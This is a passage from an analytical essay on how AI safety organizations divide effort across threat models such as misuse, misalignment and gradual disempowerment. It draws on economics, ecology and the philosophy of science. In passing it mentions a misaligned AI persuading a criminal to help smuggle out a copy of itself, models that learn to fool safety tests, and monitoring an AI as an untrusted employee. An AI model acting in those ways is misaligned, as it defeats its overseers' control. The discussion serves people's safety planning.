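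Animals face this uncertainty repeatedly. A lineage's growth multiplies across generations, so one terrible year can cancel many good ones, and evolution tends to favor types that avoid terrible years. An AI safety field might get only one attempt, but it still benefits from variety because effort on each threat model has diminishing returns, which also penalizes lopsided choices. The two reasons lead to similar allocations. In the simplest ecological case, where each type can survive in only one kind of year, the best mixture contains each type in proportion to how often its kind of year occurs. If the field followed that rule and assigned 18 people to A, 9 to B and 3 to C, it would succeed with probability 0.705 before accounting for upkeep, close to the best possible 0.711.

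The parallel is weaker in how the mixture is set. A single frog genotype can produce both fast and slow tadpoles, so it survives even if all the slow ones die. If the two kinds differed genetically, natural selection would keep changing their proportions, and it does not generally produce the mixture that is best for the whole population. AI safety organizations are more like the genetically different tadpoles, because they compete for donors and recruits and no single body decides how many of each there should be. Levins's method can therefore show that a mixture of specialists would be better, but not that one will appear.

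### Owners who can diversify for themselves

Finance has a standard argument against companies that diversify merely to reduce risk. A company that makes snow shovels could protect its profits from mild winters by also making lawnmowers. But its shareholders can already protect themselves by buying shares in a lawnmower company, which costs them very little and doesn't require a shovel maker to learn about lawnmowers. The company would have a good reason to make both products if they could share a factory.

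The managers may still want to diversify, because a shareholder might own small stakes in fifty companies, while a manager has only one job and could lose it after a run of mild winters.

The closest thing nonprofits have to a shareholder is a large donor who funds several organizations. The donor can fund one group that works on engineered pandemics and another that works on misaligned AI, so neither group needs to hedge by covering both. Staff are in the position of the managers. Someone with ten years' experience in a single threat model has good reason to want their employer to cover a few others, even if the field doesn't need it to.

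Shareholders bear the losses from the investments they choose. In AI safety, donors choose which organizations to fund, but everyone bears the losses, including billions of people who have no say. A donor who is certain that misalignment is the only serious danger may fund ten organizations that all work on it. Each might assume that others are covering misuse, and the donor loses no money if nobody is.

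Donors also have fewer options than investors, who can buy shares in almost any industry within minutes. A donor who wants to support work on a neglected threat model may find that no organization does it. Founding one takes years and requires people who believe in the work.

An investor with equal stakes in ten companies keeps nine tenths of the money if one goes bankrupt, but when several threats must all be averted, neglecting one can ruin everything. A donor therefore has to look for neglected threats, because funding a variety of organizations doesn't guarantee that every threat is covered.

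The finance argument therefore lets an organization leave hedging to others only if somebody can see the whole field and is willing to fund the work it lacks. Without such a person, a threat model that an organization ignores may have nobody working on it.

### What generalists can do better

Some work helps against several threats. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind group risks by the kind of defense they need, and they separate misuse from misalignment because stopping a malicious person differs from stopping a malicious AI. Yet they recommend monitoring and restricted access for both. A developer guards against misuse by monitoring customers who may be seeking dangerous capabilities, and against misalignment by monitoring the AI itself, much as a company's security staff would monitor an employee they don't trust.

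Anthropic is planning something similar in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals it updated in October 2026. By January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI systems to search them for suspicious behavior. The same records could help catch someone trying to steal the company's models, an employee who tampers with their training, or a model that does the same.

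The same research tools can also help with several threat models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives early-2024 estimates of the chance of catastrophe from three of them. Misalignment might arise when a model learns to predict text (5 to 10 percent, since lowered to 1 to 5 percent), when further training brings out a misaligned character it learned from that text (10 to 15 percent), or when developers train it on long tasks that reward gaining power and resources (20 to 25 percent). Researchers study such problems with "model organisms", AI models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. They have already learned a good deal about misaligned characters this way, and the paper proposes using model organisms next to study the danger from long tasks. A team that has learned to build them for one threat model doesn't have to start again for the next.

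Economists call such savings economies of scope, which arise when one organization can do two things for less than two organizations would spend doing one each. In the worked example, if a third of the generalists' productive work counts fully toward both A and B, their chance of success rises from 0.555 to 0.644, the same as the specialists'.

But specialists can share tools too. If a third of their work also counts toward both threat models, because they publish it and others can use it, they reach 0.728. Tools that serve several threat models therefore favor generalists only when the tools are hard to share. For example, records of a company's internal work are much harder to share with outsiders than a published method for inspecting neural networks.

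Generalists may also handle interacting threats better. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind imagine a misaligned AI that persuades a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Groups that specialize in misuse or misalignment might each consider this the other's problem. The researchers expect that combining the defenses against each threat will mostly be enough, though they want future research to look for defenses specific to the combination. If they are right, specialists would need to exchange results but not merge.

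Finally, a generalist can survive the failure of one of its premises. Suppose researchers refute A soon after the field has divided its people, and credence in B rises to 0.75. The three generalists covering A and B drop the upkeep on A and move all twenty-four of their productive people to B, giving the field a 0.682 chance of success. If the specialists in A cannot switch, only eight people work productively on B and the chance is 0.413. Specialists who could retrain immediately would do as well as the generalists, so the generalists' advantage depends on how long retraining takes and whether the specialist organization is willing to change.

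### Two large generalists

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued for a portfolio within one organization. The company contrasted itself with researchers who hold strong opinions about the nature of the risk, and it considered three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely enough for alignment, and the main dangers are misuse and disruption to jobs and the balance of power. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it.

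The company planned to develop better ways to make AI safe and to measure how safe it is. Both would be useful in each scenario. If alignment is easy, the measurements would show that the systems are safe. If it is impossible, the repeated failure of safety techniques would be evidence of that, and the measurements would help convince governments to stop.

One of Anthropic's arguments for interpretability shows an advantage of considering several scenarios together. If other safety research goes well, it will produce models that pass even very hard tests. But researchers would see the same results whether alignment were easy or the models had learned to fool them. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible with other methods, but only very difficult with interpretability. A group committed to either scenario could easily take the good results as confirming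 what it already believed.

However, an organization cannot hedge when the scenarios call for opposite decisions. Anthropic argued that it had to build very large models because some dangers might appear only in them, but it admitted that this work could speed up the release of dangerous technology. That would do little harm in the optimistic scenario but would bring the catastrophe closer in the pessimistic one. Anthropic had no middle option, and it chose to build the models. Separate organizations can pursue both policies, with one building models and another campaigning to stop it, although they may cancel out some of each other's work.

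Anthropic still covers several dangers, but it now organizes its plans mainly by type of danger. Its October 2026 roadmap divides the work into security, safeguards against misuse, alignment, and policy. Anthropic has retired its previous public alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most effective. It is also working on policy proposals for the pace of AI development, because speed itself could become an important risk. In its policy framework, Anthropic asks for rules on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development.

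This breadth makes coordination harder. Anthropic says that many of its goals require people in different departments to work together across reporting lines, and that it publishes the goals partly to force itself to do this. But it can also change priorities quickly. In May 2026, it postponed a project on extremely secure computing by four and a half months so that staff could work on more general security improvements. Both projects concerned security, so the staff didn't move between threat models, but separate organizations would have found even this kind of change harder to arrange.

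DeepMind is a narrower generalist. In addition to structural risks, its researchers set aside mistakes, where an AI causes harm without realizing it, because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe cases. Their misuse and misalignment work also share assumptions about future AI, including that its general abilities won't improve in large, sudden jumps. If that assumption is wrong, both programs could fail, so an organization with two threat models may be less hedged than it appears.

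Neither company is a good guide for a small nonprofit. A company that releases a powerful AI model has to both protect it against criminals and prevent it from causing harm on its own. A nonprofit with ten employees has no such product, so it can leave misalignment to others.

### When each type makes sense

The case for specializing is strongest for a small organization whose threat model requires unusual skills. A ten-person group that tests whether AI can help amateurs make pathogens would learn little from studying gradual disempowerment, and two extra upkeep positions would take up a fifth of its staff. Specializing also suits groups that recommend something drastic, such as a halt to AI development, which they could not pursue halfheartedly. In both cases, it matters that other organizations work on the remaining dangers. Investment, industry and mathematics provide some evidence of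 how much specialists gain in practice.

A group that builds monitoring tools for AI systems should probably cover both misuse and misalignment, since much of the work is the same and outsiders may not be able to reuse it. Large organizations can also cover several threat models, because assigning two people to an additional one takes only a small part of a staff of five hundred. A very small organization should do the same if it is a government's only group of advisers on AI, even if it covers each threat model badly, because nobody else will tell the government about the dangers it leaves out.

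## How specialists and generalists compare in investment, industry and mathematics

No controlled comparison of specialist and generalist AI safety organizations seems to exist, and one would be hard to make. Researchers would need dozens of similar organizations and some way to measure how much each had done to prevent a catastrophe. Venture capital firms, large companies, drug makers and mathematicians are easier to compare because they differ in how narrowly they work and leave records of how well they did. These records give some support to the portfolio argument's third premise, that an organization achieves more by concentrating, but the best-known result in drug research is evidence against it.

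### Specialized people inside broad firms

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and hope that a few will become very valuable. Like AI safety organizations, they must back ideas years before anyone can tell which are good. Some invest in one industry and others in many. Gompers, Kovner and Lerner (2009) compared the two in *Specialization and Success* and found that firms did much better when their individual investors were specialized. But if the individuals were already highly specialized, specializing the firm as a whole helped much less.

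Suppose two firms each have ten investors and put half their money into software and half into medical devices. In one, five investors handle only software and five handle only devices. In the other, all ten handle both. The firms are equally broad, but the finding suggests that the one with specialized investors will do better. Likewise, a team of biologists inside a large AI safety organization might do nearly as well as an independent group like SecureBio's. That weakens the case for separate organizations, though less so for very small ones.

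Gompers and his co-authors trace the generalists' poorer results partly to an inefficient division of money across industries. In the worked example with thirty people, the generalists narrowly beat the specialists when the work required no upkeep, but only because they matched the best split exactly. The investment evidence suggests that real generalists may not find that split.

Generalists may also be slower to notice when an industry changes. In a companion study, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues studied how venture capital firms react when the stock market signals good opportunities in an industry. Firms with the most experience in that industry increased their investments more than newcomers or firms with experience in other industries did. Investing faster did not significantly harm their results. A generalist AI safety organization can reassign people when a threat model suddenly looks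 urgent, but an organization that already works on it may see sooner what needs doing.

The main weakness of the 2009 comparison is that investors choose whether to specialize. *Specialization and Competition in the Venture Capital Industry* (2015) notes that Gompers and his co-authors did not model that choice. Investors with a talent for spotting good biotechnology companies may stick to biotechnology for that reason, while mediocre investors move between industries. In that case, telling the mediocre investors to specialize wouldn't help them. Also, not all comparisons of American venture funds find higher success rates among industry specialists.

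A venture fund can also succeed by reaching a promising company before a rival does, which makes money for the fund without necessarily increasing the industry's total returns. A fund eventually learns whether its companies were worth anything, but an AI safety organization may never learn whether its work averted a catastrophe.

### When a field speeds up

In pure mathematics, the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it easier to separate the effect of specializing from the choice to specialize. The Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians but restricted their travel, foreign publications and contact with colleagues abroad. When the Soviet system collapsed, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly gained access to a large body of unfamiliar results. As a result, work sped up much more in subfields where Soviet mathematicians had contributed more, such as integral equations, than in those where they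 had contributed less, such as commutative rings.

Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (*Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, 2019) used the Soviet collapse to study whether a field's pace affects how well specialists and generalists do in it. They followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields before the collapse, which the researchers date to 1989. Generalists came from the most diversified tenth of the mathematicians. The researchers counted each person's papers, giving more weight to those cited often, and compared how the gap between specialists and generalists changed in faster and slower subfields.

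Their main estimate is that specialists gained 83 percent on generalists in the faster subfields relative to the slower ones, where specialists fell 22 percent behind. Within the faster subfields alone, the gain was about 42 percent (0.78 × 1.83 is about 1.42).

| Comparison, before and after 1989 | Change in citation-weighted papers |
|---|---|
| Specialists relative to generalists, slower subfields | −22% |
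| Specialists relative to generalists, faster subfields | about +42% |
| Specialists in faster subfields relative to specialists in slower ones | +16% |
| Generalists in faster subfields relative to generalists in slower ones | −37% |

Teodoridis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how mathematicians find new ideas. In a slow-moving subfield, specialists gradually use up the good combinations of what they know, and generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. In a fast-moving one, specialists can absorb new results quickly and see which gaps those results fill, while generalists struggle to keep up with several literatures. In the portfolio argument's terms, keeping up with a subject takes more work when the subject starts moving faster.

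The evidence is good by the standards of this literature. The gap between the groups showed no sign of shifting before 1989. The results also held for mathematicians in Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians settled, so competition with immigrants for jobs is an unlikely explanation.

Whether mathematics as a whole benefited from having specialists is less clear. The generalists' decline contributed more to the change than the specialists' improvement did. Specialists' number of collaborators also rose by roughly half relative to generalists', and the researchers think that competition for collaborators and attention made the generalists' losses worse. Specialists may therefore have gained partly by drawing collaborators and attention away from generalists. AI safety organizations similarly compete for recruits and donors. A specialist organization that hires the best people will look productive,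 but the field gains only if those people achieve more there than they would have elsewhere.

The link between a field's pace of change and the value of specializing probably holds in AI safety too, though more strongly for some threat models than others. Researchers who study misalignment in current language models have to relearn parts of the subject whenever developers change their training methods. *Gradual Disempowerment* draws more on economics and political science, which change more slowly, so a generalist may lose less by working only part-time on the threat it describes.

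The study's scale of specialization is harder to apply to threat models. A mathematician who divided ten papers evenly between two subfields of pure mathematics counted as a generalist. Someone who divides their time between engineered viruses and misaligned AI is spread much more widely. The study is also about individuals, so, like the venture capital result, it supports specialization by people more directly than specialization by organizations.

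Teodoridis and her co-authors note that the Soviet results extended what specialists already knew. They warn that when a discovery instead overturns the foundations of a subject, specialists may lose their advantage and even resist the new ideas. This could happen in AI safety. Faster progress in language models rewards people who understand them, but if developers replaced these models with a very different kind of system, some of that expertise would become obsolete.

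### Why broad companies can look worse than they are

Shareholders can diversify for themselves, so a company should be worth less to them if breadth makes it less efficient. Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, estimated what each part of a diversified company would be worth as an independent business, based on companies in the same industry, and compared the total with the company's actual value. From 1986 to 1991, diversified American companies were worth 13 to 15 percent less on average than the sum of their parts.

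The loss was smaller when a company's businesses were in related industries. Berger and Ofek attributed part of the loss to overinvestment and to cross-subsidies, in which a company supports a weak business with money from a stronger one. AI safety organizations could have the same problem. A generalist might keep funding a weak program with general donations that its strongest program attracted, whereas a specialist with one weak program would find it harder to raise money.

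The size of the loss is much more doubtful, because companies that diversify may already differ from other companies before they do so. Suppose a snow-shovel company worth $100 million buys a lawnmower company worth $160 million, when a typical lawnmower company of that size is worth $200 million. The merged company is worth $260 million. Berger and Ofek's method would compare that with $300 million, using the value of the typical lawnmower company, and would show a loss of 13 percent even though the merger did no harm.

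Graham, Lemmon and Wolf investigated this possibility in *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?* by examining companies that had made acquisitions or reported more lines of business than before. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2002), an association of investment professionals, the acquired businesses were typically already worth significantly less than their industry's benchmark. Merging them into a larger company then made diversification look harmful.

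Villalonga (2004), in *Diversification Discount or Premium?*, questioned the data as well. Earlier researchers had relied on the business segments that companies report, which are defined differently from company to company. She used a census database of individual establishments across the US economy to define business units more consistently. In a sample where the companies' own figures showed a discount, she found a premium, and it persisted when she varied the sample and the measure of diversification. It is therefore unclear whether diversified companies are worth less than focused ones, and even less clear whether diversifying lowers a company's value.

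AI safety organizations have no share price, so the discount and the premium don't apply to them directly, but the dispute over causes does. If organizations that cover several threat models seem to achieve little, it may be because they broadened after their original work stalled. A fair test would have to compare each organization's work before and after it broadened, and include similar organizations that stayed narrow.

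### Where breadth has helped

Drug companies, unlike conglomerates, resemble AI safety organizations in that research is a large part of their work. In *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers*, Henderson and Cockburn (1996) obtained detailed internal data on research programs, each working on a particular disease such as depression, and counted the patents each program filed. Programs in companies with a wider range of research filed more patents, apparently because they could use knowledge from the company's other programs and were better at absorbing knowledge from outside.

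This is the main evidence here that breadth can make an organization more productive. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005) report in *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D* that the data came from ten American and European companies that did about a quarter of the world's drug research, and in some cases covered thirty years. But patents measure the number of inventions better than their value. In an earlier draft of the study, Henderson and Cockburn (1993) found no evidence of increasing returns to scale, while the published paper credits larger research efforts with economies of scale, though both versions report a benefit from breadth.

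Four pharmaceutical companies and the Sloan Foundation funded the draft by Henderson and Cockburn. The published paper suggests that society might tolerate the market power of large drug companies in return for better innovation. That conclusion is convenient for the sponsors. It may still be right, but independent confirmation would be valuable.

Later work only partly confirms this. In 2001, the same two economists studied clinical trials at the ten companies and again found that breadth helped. According to Danzon and her co-authors, the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for lasting differences between companies. The broader companies may simply have been better run.

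Danzon and her co-authors then studied a much larger group, 961 companies that developed drugs in the United States between 1988 and 2000. Of these, 776 had no more than three drugs in development. The researchers measured whether drugs passed each of three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety, phase 2 tests effectiveness in a small group of patients, and phase 3 tests it in a large group. A company whose experience was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few disease areas had a 4.4 percentage point higher success rate in phase 3. The average success rate in that phase was 61.2 percent.

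This partly reverses the earlier finding, and the researchers suggest that specializing may help small and medium-sized companies in particular. But the result was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. It did not hold up when they allowed for lasting differences among the 22 largest companies, and it did not appear in phase 1.

Experience in the disease area that a drug targeted made no detectable difference to its success in any phase, which complicates the case for specialists. Overall experience seemed to matter more. The predicted success rate in phase 3 was 51 percent for a company that had developed one drug and 81 percent for a company that had developed thirty. However, this result also failed the check for lasting differences, and the two kinds of experience overlap so much that they are hard to separate. Perhaps companies mainly learn how to run large trials,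 a skill that applies to many diseases. Some AI safety skills, such as explaining a technical danger to legislators, probably also apply to many threat models.

A narrow company can also gain experience from a partner. Drugs that companies developed in an alliance were 9 percentage points more likely to pass phase 2 and 14 points more likely to pass phase 3. Alliances may not explain the whole difference, since large companies may have chosen promising drugs to begin with. Still, alliances became more common in the later phases, when trials are larger and more complex. A small AI safety group could similarly do the work that needs its own expertise and find a partner for the rest.

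The drug data also include evidence about whole fields, which is more relevant to the portfolio argument. When industry-wide experience in a disease area was one standard deviation higher, a drug's chance of passing phase 1 was almost 2 percentage points higher, which suggests that companies learned from one another about safety testing. Its chance of passing phase 3 was about 6.5 percentage points lower. This may be because companies in a crowded area had to attempt harder problems after others solved the easy ones, which would be consistent with the argument's premise of diminishing returns. But regulators may also have demanded more from new drugs where good ones already existed, and AI safety has no equivalent of that.

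### What this suggests for a small, fast-moving field

The best-supported lesson is that individual researchers should specialize when their subject changes quickly. The evidence for specialized organizations is weaker, and the early drug research suggests that teams with different specialties might even help one another inside a large organization. Most AI safety organizations are closer in size to the small drug companies than to the ten very large ones in the early data. This favors specializing, but only slightly, because the result for smaller companies is fragile.

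In the example with thirty people and no upkeep, specialists and generalists are so evenly matched that specialists do better if generalists are just 1 percent less productive. A slight advantage could therefore decide between them, even one far below the 42 percent that specialists had in the faster parts of mathematics. The field needs to know only which type of organization is more productive, and none of these studies settles that.

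A large productivity advantage would not make up for specialists all choosing the same threat model. Suppose all three specialists work on A, the threat model with a probability of 0.6, and are 42 percent more productive than generalists. The field then succeeds with probability 0.592, below the generalists' 0.711. However productive the specialists become, the probability cannot exceed 0.6, because nobody is working on B or C.

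## Whether organizations spread out without a central plan

Nobody assigns AI safety organizations to threat models. The portfolio argument's fourth premise requires them to cover different ones, which happens only if the separate choices of founders, staff and donors happen to produce that spread. Scientists choose research topics in much the same way, and philosophers and economists have modeled when scientists spread across topics and when they cluster on a few.

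### Three founders

Suppose again that the field gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, that only one of them is correct, and that thirty people form three organizations of ten. Each organization specializes and assigns two people to upkeep, leaving eight for productive work.

If the founders share these credences and ignore one another, all three choose A. The field then succeeds with probability 0.546, slightly below the 0.555 that three generalists covering A and B would achieve, even though no founder is wrong about which threat model is most likely.

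Founders do much better if they enter one at a time, can see what the existing organizations work on, and care about the field's total chance of success. The first founder chooses A, which raises that chance from zero to 0.330. Another organization on A would add 0.148, but one on B would add 0.165, so the second founder chooses B. The third founder could add 0.148 on A, 0.074 on B or 0.055 on C, and chooses A. The total is then 0.644, the highest that three specialists of this size can achieve. If more founders follow the same rule, the sixth is the first to choose C.

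The second founder's decision is close, but the field ends up with two organizations on A and one on B either way. A second founder who thought A was three times as likely as B would choose A, and the third would then choose B unless they thought A was about five times as likely.

It matters more that the founders decide one at a time. If all three start on A and then notice that nobody is working on B, any one of them could raise the field's chance of success from 0.546 to 0.644 by moving to B. But if all three move at once, the chance of success falls to 0.273.

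Founders can also spread out without knowing anything about one another if they disagree about which threat model is most likely. If each favors a different one, A, B and C get one organization each, and the field succeeds with probability 0.551. This is barely better than putting all three organizations on A, because C gets as many people as A despite being one sixth as likely. But the probability is 0.551 whichever threat model is correct, whereas the founders who took turns are certain to fail if C is correct. People who distrust their credences might therefore prefer to have one organization on each threat model.

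Real disagreements are unlikely to be so tidy. If each founder independently has a 60 percent chance of favoring A, 30 percent for B and 10 percent for C, the field's average chance of success is 0.561. About a third of the time, nobody works on B.

| How the founders choose | Organizations on A, B and C | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Same credences, ignoring one another | 3, 0, 0 | 0.546 |
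| In turn, to help the field | 2, 1, 0 | 0.644 |
| Each favors a different threat model | 1, 1, 1 | 0.551 |
| Each favors one at random, in proportion to the credences | varies | 0.561 on average |
| All leave A for B at once | 0, 3, 0 | 0.273 |

### Crowding and the wish for credit

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or guess and build models out of toy parts. They all agree that X-rays give each of them the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only the toy models would have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

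Kitcher assumes that extra people on a method eventually add less and less. In the first formula he tries, n researchers have a p(1 − e^(−kn)) chance of success. The worked example has the same form, with the credence as p and 1/10 as k. The community should divide N researchers between two methods whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. For thirty people choosing between A and B, the difference is 0.69 and kN is 3, so dividing them is clearly better.

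Kitcher accepts that a chemist can believe one method is better and still use the other, but doesn't think this solves the problem. Someone who only wants to find the truth has every reason to use the more promising method. Working on the less promising one makes sense only if you take into account what everyone else is doing. The second founder likewise has to build an organization around B while believing that A is twice as likely.

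One of Kitcher's historical examples is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, even though geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a few people persisted, even if the evidence at the time made their choice look irrational.

People may also spread out for selfish reasons. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win. Each person's chance of winning is then the chance that their method works, divided by the number of people using it. As more people choose the most promising method, each one's chance falls, until someone would have a better chance with another method. A community of people who selfishly pursue the prize can therefore outperform one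 whose members care only about the truth.

However, this doesn't help the three founders. When all three work on A, each has a 0.182 chance of getting the credit, a third of the field's 0.546 chance of success. A founder who moved to B would have only a 0.165 chance, so they all stay. Kitcher's result doesn't cover cases like this because it requires a field large enough for the less promising method to get most of the people it can use. If a fourth organization enters and all four work on A, each has a 0.144 chance, so one of them does better by working on B. The field then succeeds with probability 0.711, close to the 0.718 it would get from two organizations on each method.

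The desire for credit also spreads people out better when individuals choose what to work on than when organizations of ten do. If the thirty people each chose for themselves and there were no upkeep, 24 would settle on A and six on B, and the field would succeed with probability 0.681. A field of three hundred would have about 181 people on A, 91 on B and 28 on C, roughly in proportion to the credences. The best split for a field that size is 108, 101 and 91, so the desire for credit still puts too many people on A, but every threat model is covered.

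Moving in groups helps when a small team would achieve nothing. Kitcher notes that one researcher who switches to an unpopular method can't make it productive, but a laboratory director who brings a whole team might.

Science usually gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, a custom known as the priority rule. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the rule as a way to allocate researchers among programs for society's benefit. As Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) explain in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, he compares it with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. Marge spreads scientists out because latecomers to a popular project add little. Under the priority rule, more scientists join the project most likely to succeed, which Strevens argues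 is closer to the best allocation.

Marge works better than the priority rule for the three founders. A third organization on A adds 0.067, while the first on B adds 0.165, so one founder moves to B and the field reaches 0.644. The priority rule keeps all three on A if the organizations working on the correct threat model are equally likely to finish first. An extra incentive to join the favorite is harmful when the field is so small that every organization is already working on the favorite.

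*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) makes a different objection, which is that Strevens's defense of the priority rule depends on findings that hold up when repeated, while the rule discourages people from repeating the work. In AI safety, a group that confirmed another group's worrying test result might help the field more than one that ran a new test, but it would probably get less attention.

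### What people need to know about one another

Kitcher and Strevens assume that everyone knows how many people are working on each project and how its chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated what happens when people lack this information. In their main simulation, 500 researchers chose between two projects that offered the same reward and were equally likely to succeed with enough people, but one needed more people. Rewards followed the Marge scheme. Each researcher could see only the colleagues within a certain distance on a square map 35 units wide, where greater distance meant harder communication.

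When everyone could see everyone else, the researchers divided themselves well between the two projects. When they could see no farther than 12 units, most of them worked on the easier project, which already had more than enough people. At less than 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one. Researchers who know about only a few of their competitors overestimate how much they would add to a crowded project.

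Disagreement about how hard the projects were also caused mistakes, though smaller ones. It put 1 to 7 percent of the 500 researchers on the wrong project, depending on how widely opinions varied, or nearly 12 percent when the projects differed more in difficulty. When researchers both disagreed and had very limited vision, the two errors partly canceled out because some people overrated the harder project and joined it.

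Muldoon and Weisberg also question what it means for a project to have a 25 percent chance of success, for example. Phlogiston chemistry, which explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, was never going to explain how chemicals really react, so its chance was zero from the start. They conclude that such probabilities are bets, and that different people will bet differently. Credences in threat models are also bets that vary from person to person.

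Three founders need less information to spread out than 500 researchers do. If the third founder knows about the organization on A but has never heard of the one on B, they also choose B, and the field succeeds with probability 0.570. This is well below 0.644 but better than if no founder had looked at what the others were working on.

### Keeping a rival view alive

In the models so far, people choose a project without learning anything from the work itself. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied groups whose opinions change as evidence comes in. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model using doctors who must choose between two drugs:

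1. The old drug works half the time. The new one works either 50.1 or 49.9 percent of the time, and the doctors don't know which. In fact, it is slightly better.
2. Each doctor begins with a random credence that the new drug is better and prescribes it if that credence is above 0.5.
3. In each round, every doctor gives the preferred drug to 1,000 patients and counts the successes.
4. The doctors revise their credences by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. They use their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Then the next round begins.

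The simulation ends when every doctor is nearly certain that the new drug is better, or when every doctor has gone back to the old one. Once they have all gone back, nobody collects data on the new drug, so they can never discover their mistake.

Bad luck can easily cause this. Suppose a doctor with a credence of 0.52 tries the new drug and it helps only 480 of the 1,000 patients. This happens about one time in ten even though the new drug is better. Her credence falls to 0.48, and she returns to the old drug. If she shares the result, any colleague with a credence between 0.5 and 0.54 who has no other evidence will do the same.

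Zollman compared groups in which every doctor hears from all the others with groups arranged in a ring, where each hears from only two neighbors. The ring more often reached the right answer, because an unlucky result could persuade only a few doctors at once while others kept testing the new drug. But *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) reports that groups of ten agreed on the truth about five times faster when everyone was in contact.

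The ring preserves transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for people to test each one and then gives way to agreement. Stubbornness can also preserve it. If the doctors start with very firm opinions, one bad result won't change their minds, and they can safely share everything they learn. But if they are both stubborn and poorly connected, they get too little evidence to change their minds, and the group may never agree.

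Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in a similar way. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. Most researchers then stopped looking for a bacterial cause and focused on stomach acid. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, and it took about thirty years for Robin Warren and Barry Marshall to show that bacteria cause most ulcers. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He persisted, but he couldn't get his results published and was too isolated to persuade anyone else.

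Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model under many more conditions and found that the ring has an advantage only when the problem is hard, the group is small and each round produces little data. The model therefore doesn't show that researchers should generally talk less. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage is below 2 percentage points if the better drug works 51 percent of the time, and it disappears at 52.5 percent. With a hundred doctors and Zollman's original drugs, the fully connected group reaches the right answer 99.1 percent of the time and takes 20 rounds on average. The ring always reaches the right answer but takes 1,977 rounds on average.

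Rosenstock and her co-authors also find it odd to restrict information when good data is hardest to get. They prefer that some people keep testing the less promising option, or that everyone demand more data before settling a question. Either measure keeps both options open without hiding results.

The evidence for transient diversity itself is stronger, since Rosenstock and her co-authors found it necessary for good results in all the models they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* reaches a similar conclusion about teams and argues that habit, unreliable communication and sparse networks often help for the same reason, because they delay agreement. The portfolio argument should therefore rely on the benefits of delaying agreement, and not on any one way of delaying it. Delay also does harm, since people go on using the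 worse drug while the group decides.

### Searching an unknown landscape

The doctors choose between two existing drugs. In a simulation published in 2009, Weisberg and Muldoon instead had researchers explore a large space of possible approaches. Weisberg describes this space as a landscape in which each patch of ground is an approach, meaning a particular combination of question, instruments, method of analysis and background theory. The height of the ground is how significant the results would be. Researchers know how high they have been and what some colleagues have found, but they can learn how good any other approach is only by trying it.

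Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that researchers should deliberately look for new approaches and that a community does better when it divides its labor. If this were right, it would support the portfolio argument, because an organization that avoided heavily studied threat models would be useful even if it knew very little about the alternatives.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, dispute both conclusions. They argue that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and they identify errors behind the claim that the simulation gives a reason to divide labor. After extending the model, they also doubt that researchers gain much from learning from one another when the landscape is complex. The portfolio argument should therefore not rest on the 2009 simulation. Kitcher's case for dividing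 labor doesn't depend on it, since it requires only diminishing returns and credences that are not too far apart.

### Methods, theories and threat models

The models differ in what researchers choose between. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) points out that the literature treats these options as interchangeable, even though Kitcher's main examples are methods, Strevens's are research programs, and those of the economists Brock and Durlauf are theories. They are not interchangeable in AI safety, where methods resemble research agendas, while theories about what is true are closer to threat models.

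Kitcher analyzed theories separately, and his reason for dividing scientists between them is different. Suppose two rival theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂, which add up to 1. If all the scientists work on the first theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If they divide, the community gains a smaller amount, u₂, if their work settles the dispute, and nothing if it doesn't. Let p be the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. Dividing is then better when

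p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

For example, if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and u₂ is half of u₁, the scientists should divide only if p is above 0.4.

In this model, dividing the work helps only by revealing which theory is true. But the portfolio argument assumes that nobody will know in time which threat model is right. With so little chance of settling the question, the model implies that everybody should work on the more likely theory. Kitcher's model of theories therefore gives the portfolio argument little support, and may count against it.

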